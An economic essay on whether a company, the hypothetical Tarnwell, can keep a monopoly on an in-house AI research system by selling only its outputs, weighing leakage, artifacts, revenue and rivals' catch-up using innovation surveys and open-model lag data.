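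The reports become harder to keep confidential as more offices receive them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Officials in more states would then know about the most capable internal systems and could leak what they had read. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says California still has to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, so the present risk may be that regulators know too little.

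Reporting a capability to a regulator can threaten a company's monopoly even if the report never leaks. Fromer discusses requiring companies to license their secrets to competitors for a fee, and notes that this works only if someone knows the secret exists. Once a regulator knows what Tarnwell's system can do, the government could order the company to share it.

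## The argument that selling only outputs keeps the capability in, premise by premise

The case that Tarnwell can keep its capability by selling only drugs has five premises:

1. An AI research system that its owner uses only in-house is a process innovation.
2. Process innovations leak slowly.
3. The artifacts that the owner sells carry little information about the system.
4. The owner can earn enough from selling artifacts alone.
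5. Rivals cannot build an equal system themselves.

If all five premises hold, the owner's monopoly on the capability lasts. The fourth matters because an owner that runs short of money will start selling access.

### The research system as a process

The first premise is true by definition, because the OECD counts new ways of developing products as business processes. But the old surveys were about production processes such as copper refining, so someone could agree that Tarnwell's system is a process and still doubt that the surveys apply to it.

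The argument still works without the label, though. Factory methods stayed secret mainly because buyers could not see them in the goods, and a patient cannot see Tarnwell's system in a tablet either. AI companies also guard their research methods much as manufacturers guard their plants. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic showed METR internal evidence but kept the right to redact anything that was not public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

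METR could still publish its main conclusions. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI doing research probably accounted for most of the speedup. Competitors learned that using AI heavily in research speeds up progress, but not how Anthropic does it. The redactions are good evidence of which secrets Anthropic thinks are valuable, but not of how well it keeps them.

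### Leaks that come too late to matter

Mansfield found that the details of a new product or process generally leaked out within about a year, which is a short time for a monopoly. Managers' answers in the Yale survey also varied a good deal. Levin and colleagues grouped the 130 industries by how well various methods protected new processes, and in one group of 38, no method worked very well. Secrecy averaged 2.8 out of 7 there, and the best method, sales and service, averaged only 4.7. In the other 92 industries, secrecy averaged about 4.6. The grouping is rough, since industries in the same group still differed widely, and nobody knows which group an AI research system would resemble. Someone who stole the weights would also get the whole system at once.

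The best reply is that the owner keeps improving the system, while a leak gives a rival only the version that existed on the day it leaked. In the Yale data, the managers and industries that rated secrecy highly for processes also tended to rate being first and moving quickly down the learning curve highly. One reading is that a secret mostly gives its owner time to improve. If Tarnwell's system is far better by the time a rival gets last year's version working, the rival has a useful tool but cannot match Tarnwell.

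"Slowly" therefore has to mean slowly compared with the owner's progress. A one-year lead may be worth little in copper refining, where methods change gradually, and a great deal in AI.

### Artifacts that reveal more than a drug

A drug reveals very little about the system that designed it, and a few dozen drugs a year are too little data to train a model on. Other artifacts are less safe to sell, because a chip can speed up a rival's research and a catalogue of predictions can serve as training data.

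AI is also making it cheaper to work backward from an artifact. A security fix, for example, shows where the flaw was, just as a tablet shows which molecule works. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment with GLM 5.3, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model studied security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. For six releases, it turned the fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each.

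The experiment did not show how anyone had originally found the flaws, so it does not refute the premise. But it suggests that people will learn whatever an artifact can reveal, and sooner than sellers expect. Tarnwell can respond by selling only artifacts that reveal little. That makes the third premise easier to defend, but it makes the fourth harder, because the company gives up whatever it could have earned from chips, software and data.

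### Earning enough from outputs alone

In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece asked why innovators so often make less money than their imitators. Much of his answer concerns complementary assets, which are what else a company needs to profit from an invention, such as factories, a sales force and after-sales service. EMI, a British company best known for its records, introduced the first CT scanner in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI was not ready to provide. Within six years EMI had lost its lead, and within eight it had left the business.

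Some complementary assets are easy to hire. Tarnwell can pay a contractor to press tablets, because many companies do. Other assets suit only one kind of product. Teece calls an asset cospecialised if it and the innovation depend on each other. The Yale managers rated sales and service the best way to protect the returns from a new product. Levin and colleagues thought this was consistent with Teece's emphasis on such assets.

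Teece's argument implies that an AI company without laboratories or trial staff could have a research system that produces excellent molecules and still lose most of the profit to drug companies. But he also argues that an innovator whose invention is hard to copy has time to build or hire what it lacks, so an AI company could spend several years becoming a drug company while its system stayed secret. If the system leaked early, the company would probably lose to competitors that already had the trials and the sales force. The premise about earnings therefore depends partly on the premises about leaks.

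Wesley Cohen and Steven Klepper explained in *Firm Size and the Nature of Innovation within Industries* (1996) why a new process is worth more to a larger firm. If a new method saves $2 on every unit, a firm that makes a million units a year gains $2 million and one that makes ten million gains $20 million, although developing the method cost them the same. Cohen and Klepper assumed that firms profit from a new process mainly by using it on their own output, and that the process does not make them grow very fast. A new product can more easily win new customers or earn licence fees. They therefore expected larger firms to devote a larger share of their research to processes, and patent data from American manufacturers supported this.

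By the same reasoning, Tarnwell gives up income by not selling access to its system. Suppose the drug industry runs 1,000 development programmes a year, Tarnwell runs 20 of them, and the system is worth $30 million to each programme. Using the system only in-house gains Tarnwell $600 million a year. If it also sold access to everyone else for half the system's value to them, it would earn another $14.7 billion a year. To gain as much without selling access, Tarnwell would have to run about 510 programmes itself, a little over half the industry's total.

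The example assumes that a programme gains as much from the system when every competitor has it too. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, an essay written for a blog prize, argues that this is often wrong. In financial trading, a pattern is worth more to one firm that alone knows about it than to two firms combined, because trading against each other shrinks their profit. An owner that keeps its model in-house also doesn't have to share the gain with customers. For these reasons, the essay predicts that AI companies will set up their own businesses, starting with trading. It estimates the trading industry's net revenue at about $200 billion a year and that of the largest firms at up to $50 billion.

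Trading suits this strategy unusually well because a trading firm needs few of Teece's complementary assets beyond capital and fast connections. In drugs, the first company to patent a molecule can block others from using it, but a second company with the same system could work on a different disease. An edge in drug discovery would therefore probably lose value more slowly as it spread than an edge in trading, which strengthens the case for selling access.

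The essay also argues that AI companies selling access cannot raise their prices much, since cheaper competitors catch up within 6 to 12 months. If so, an owner who refuses to sell access gives up less than today's revenue suggests. The essay offers little direct evidence that companies are already moving away from selling access. It cites rumours that one AI company trades for itself, and Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio, which might help Anthropic discover drugs but could also help it sell AI to drug companies.

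### Moving into customers' markets

Dinneen and Vagle (2026), in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, describe another way for an AI company to get into industries it doesn't know. When a law firm or software company uses a model all day, its prompts, files and corrections reveal a great deal about how it works. The AI company could learn from them and then compete with its customer. Dinneen and Vagle think software and legal services are most exposed, because what customers type in is close to the product they sell. They expect factories to follow once companies license robots that collect data as they work.

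Dinneen and Vagle say it is unclear whether any AI company does this yet. The major providers promise not to train on business customers' data, but Dinneen and Vagle consider these promises vague, and a customer would find it very hard to detect a breach. American antitrust law would offer little protection, because a new competitor normally increases competition in the customer's market. But they also say that customers' prompts might not contain the tacit knowledge needed to run the business, and that if several AI companies are equally good, none can force customers to hand over data.

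An owner that sells only outputs has no customers typing into its system, so it learns nothing from them about law or chip-making. An AI company might therefore sell access first to gain from its customers the industry knowledge that AI companies usually lack, then withdraw its best model and sell the outputs itself. But its former customers would already have had query access, and so a chance to distil the model.

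A company that already has the complementary assets is in a much better position. Tarnwell has laboratories, trial staff and a sales force, so it could probably earn enough from drugs to keep going. But if its competitors sell access and spend the revenue on computing power, staying profitable may not be enough, because Tarnwell may have to match their spending to keep its system ahead.

### Rivals who do their own research

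The fifth premise is the hardest to defend, because Tarnwell can't do much to make it true. The Yale managers rated independent research 4.76 out of 7 as a way of learning about a competitor's new process, higher than any other route. Even in the 19 of 130 industries where managers rated almost every route low, independent research came first at 4.3, while hiring the competitor's researchers scored 2.4.

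One manager who tested the questionnaire said that working out what a competitor had done could help a company's own research in areas unrelated to the copying. A rival that tried to match Tarnwell through independent research might therefore end up with a different system that was better at some things.

Recent AI history offers similar evidence. Several groups built systems comparable to AlphaFold 3 within months without using its server for training, and Anthropic announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result six weeks after OpenAI's October release. Models from three companies that kept their weights and many of their methods secret also scored nearly the same on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of ability. In the spring 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156, with overlapping margins of error.

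The reply is that matching a system takes time, and the leader may improve a lot while the rival works. How much this helps Tarnwell depends on how far behind the rival is and how fast such systems are improving.

### How far behind rivals are

Researchers have mostly measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best models that companies sell. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared each major open model with the first publicly sold closed model to match its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

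Raschka's examples trailed closed models by about two to six months at release. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind OpenAI's o1-preview. After release, the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

Other measurements show broadly similar lags for general ability and longer lags for some skills. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. For finding and exploiting security flaws, Barry found a lag of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), while the UK's AI institute put it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

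The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 sets of test questions. Open models trailed by about 4 to 6 months on public sets and by 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot see. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably more accurate.

All these lags could understate or overstate Tarnwell's lead. They start when a company puts a model on sale, and Raschka points out that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A lab that used each model in-house for nine months before selling it would be a year ahead of open models even if the published lag were only three months. The developers of the open models could also query the closed ones and train on their answers, which Tarnwell's rivals cannot do. Both points suggest a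 longer lead for Tarnwell. But its most dangerous rivals are probably other well-funded companies with secret systems, and those may be much closer than any open model. Epoch AI's average lag of four months corresponds to 8 points on its index, or about 2 points a month. At that rate, the leading American companies' scores in the spring of 2026 were about a month apart.

### What a lag is worth

METR measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Suppose the leader's time horizon doubles every D months, and a rival reaches each level L months after the leader. The rival then stands where the leader stood L months ago. Since that time the leader's horizon has doubled L/D times, so the leader is ahead by a factor of

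gap = 2^(L / D).

METR's November report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a lag of 12 months means 3.3 doublings, or a gap of about 10 times in time horizon, and a lag of 18 months means five doublings, or 32 times. The table also shows a doubling time of 5.5 months, which Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used for closed models in September, and one of 12 months for comparison.

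| Rival's lag | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 2.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 4.5 times | 2 times |
| 18 months | 32 times | 9.7 times | 2.8 times |

In METR's November tests, public models managed tasks of up to 27 hours. By the formula, a rival 12 months behind would manage tasks of about 2.7 hours, and one 18 months behind about 50 minutes. As a rough check, the formula gives a time horizon of 35 minutes for March 2025, 20 months earlier, when METR measured about an hour. Progress over those 20 months was therefore somewhat slower than the formula assumes, with a doubling about every 4.2 months, though part of the difference may come from METR's new and harder tasks.

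So the same secret is worth much more when progress is fast. In the 1980s, a company whose process leaked after a year might have lost most of its advantage. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a rival that gets Tarnwell's system after a year has one with a tenth of the time horizon of Tarnwell's current system. This is the best argument for the second premise, and it also supports the fifth, because it applies equally to a rival that builds its own system a year late.

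### When the calculation fails

The formula assumes that the rival improves as fast as the leader. Mozilla's estimates suggest that open models have lately improved faster, doubling their time horizons every 3.9 months against 5.5 for closed models. Mozilla put the open models' lag at 4.4 months, which means the closed models' time horizons were 1.74 times as long. If both rates continued, the open models would catch up in about 11 months. These estimates are fragile, and the gap has lasted for years, but they show that the formula's result depends heavily on the two rates being equal.

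A leader that uses its system to improve the system could instead pull away. If sole use of the system let Tarnwell double its time horizon every 1.8 months while its rivals took 3.6, the ratio between their time horizons would grow tenfold every year, and the rivals' lag in months would grow too. This worry is more than theoretical, because METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. But competitors also use AI in their research, and the finding doesn't show that Anthropic gained more from it than they did.

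Abilities may also level off. Predictions of whether a molecule will cure a disease may reach a limit that more computing can't overcome, because the necessary facts about the human body are missing. Suppose the leader reaches such a limit with its rival 18 months behind. The gap is 32-fold on that day, 10-fold six months later, and gone after 18 months. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, but that finding concerned AI research, which needs few experiments on living things.

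Sometimes a less capable system is enough. Mozilla compared a closed model that could handle tasks of about 12 hours with an open one several months behind. It concluded that either would do for tasks under eight hours and neither for tasks over 12, so the closed model's lead mattered only for tasks between those lengths. By Mozilla's own ratio the lower limit should be nearer seven hours, but that doesn't change the conclusion. A rival with a weaker system could take longer over each molecule, or split the work into shorter tasks and have chemists check each one. Since a drug then spends years in trials, a few extra months at the start might hardly matter.

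A brief lead can also be worth more than the formula implies. If Tarnwell's system is for a year the only one that can find a certain kind of molecule, the company can file patents on many of them, and a patent normally lasts 20 years from filing. Its monopoly on those molecules would then outlast its monopoly on the capability by nearly two decades.

It is harder to say what "ten times" means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty does not rise evenly with length. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. The relationship is more regular beyond 30 minutes, the range that concerns Tarnwell. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further,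 arguing that no existing measure of AI has a scale on which one step always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. If so, Tarnwell can conclude from a tenfold longer time horizon that its system is ahead, but not how many more drugs it will find.

The estimated doubling time is more robust than the estimated time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger who writes as ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete METR's tasks. The time horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. An error that shifts every system's time horizon by the same factor cancels out when one horizon is divided by another, but an error in the doubling time changes the ratio. A 10% error in either direction would change the ratio for a 12-month lag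 from 10 to between 8 and 13, and the ratio for an 18-month lag from 32 to between 23 and 47.

Time horizons on test questions may also be a poor guide to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared test-based estimates with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, extrapolating from the tests gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

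Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible for anyone, which would lower the internal figures. But if practical ability does improve that much more slowly, the right-hand column of the table is a better guide, and a year's lag might amount to a factor of two.

### Which premises the argument needs

The argument requires that rivals cannot build an equal system. If they can, the monopoly ends even if no employee talks and no drug reveals anything. But Tarnwell only needs rivals to stay far enough behind that its current system can do valuable things theirs cannot.

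Slow leakage and uninformative artifacts are both necessary, because a rival needs only one way to get the capability. Each can partly fail without ending the monopoly. Tarnwell could survive the theft of an old version of its system if it had since built a much better one, and it could stop selling any artifact that revealed too much. It would be much harder to stay ahead of a thief who got the current version, particularly if the thief could use it to build the next one.

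The argument would be only slightly weaker if the system were not a process innovation, because that premise just lets the argument use the old surveys as support. If an AI system is really a new kind of thing, the argument depends on whether the capability leaks through people, files and artifacts, which researchers can study directly.

The premise about earnings could be false without the capability getting out. A government or a patient investor might pay for the system without asking for a profit, however poorly the outputs sold. Without such a backer, Tarnwell would have to stop selling only outputs and start selling access, perhaps to a weaker version distilled from its best system. It could still have a monopoly on the best system, but rivals could query something derived from it.
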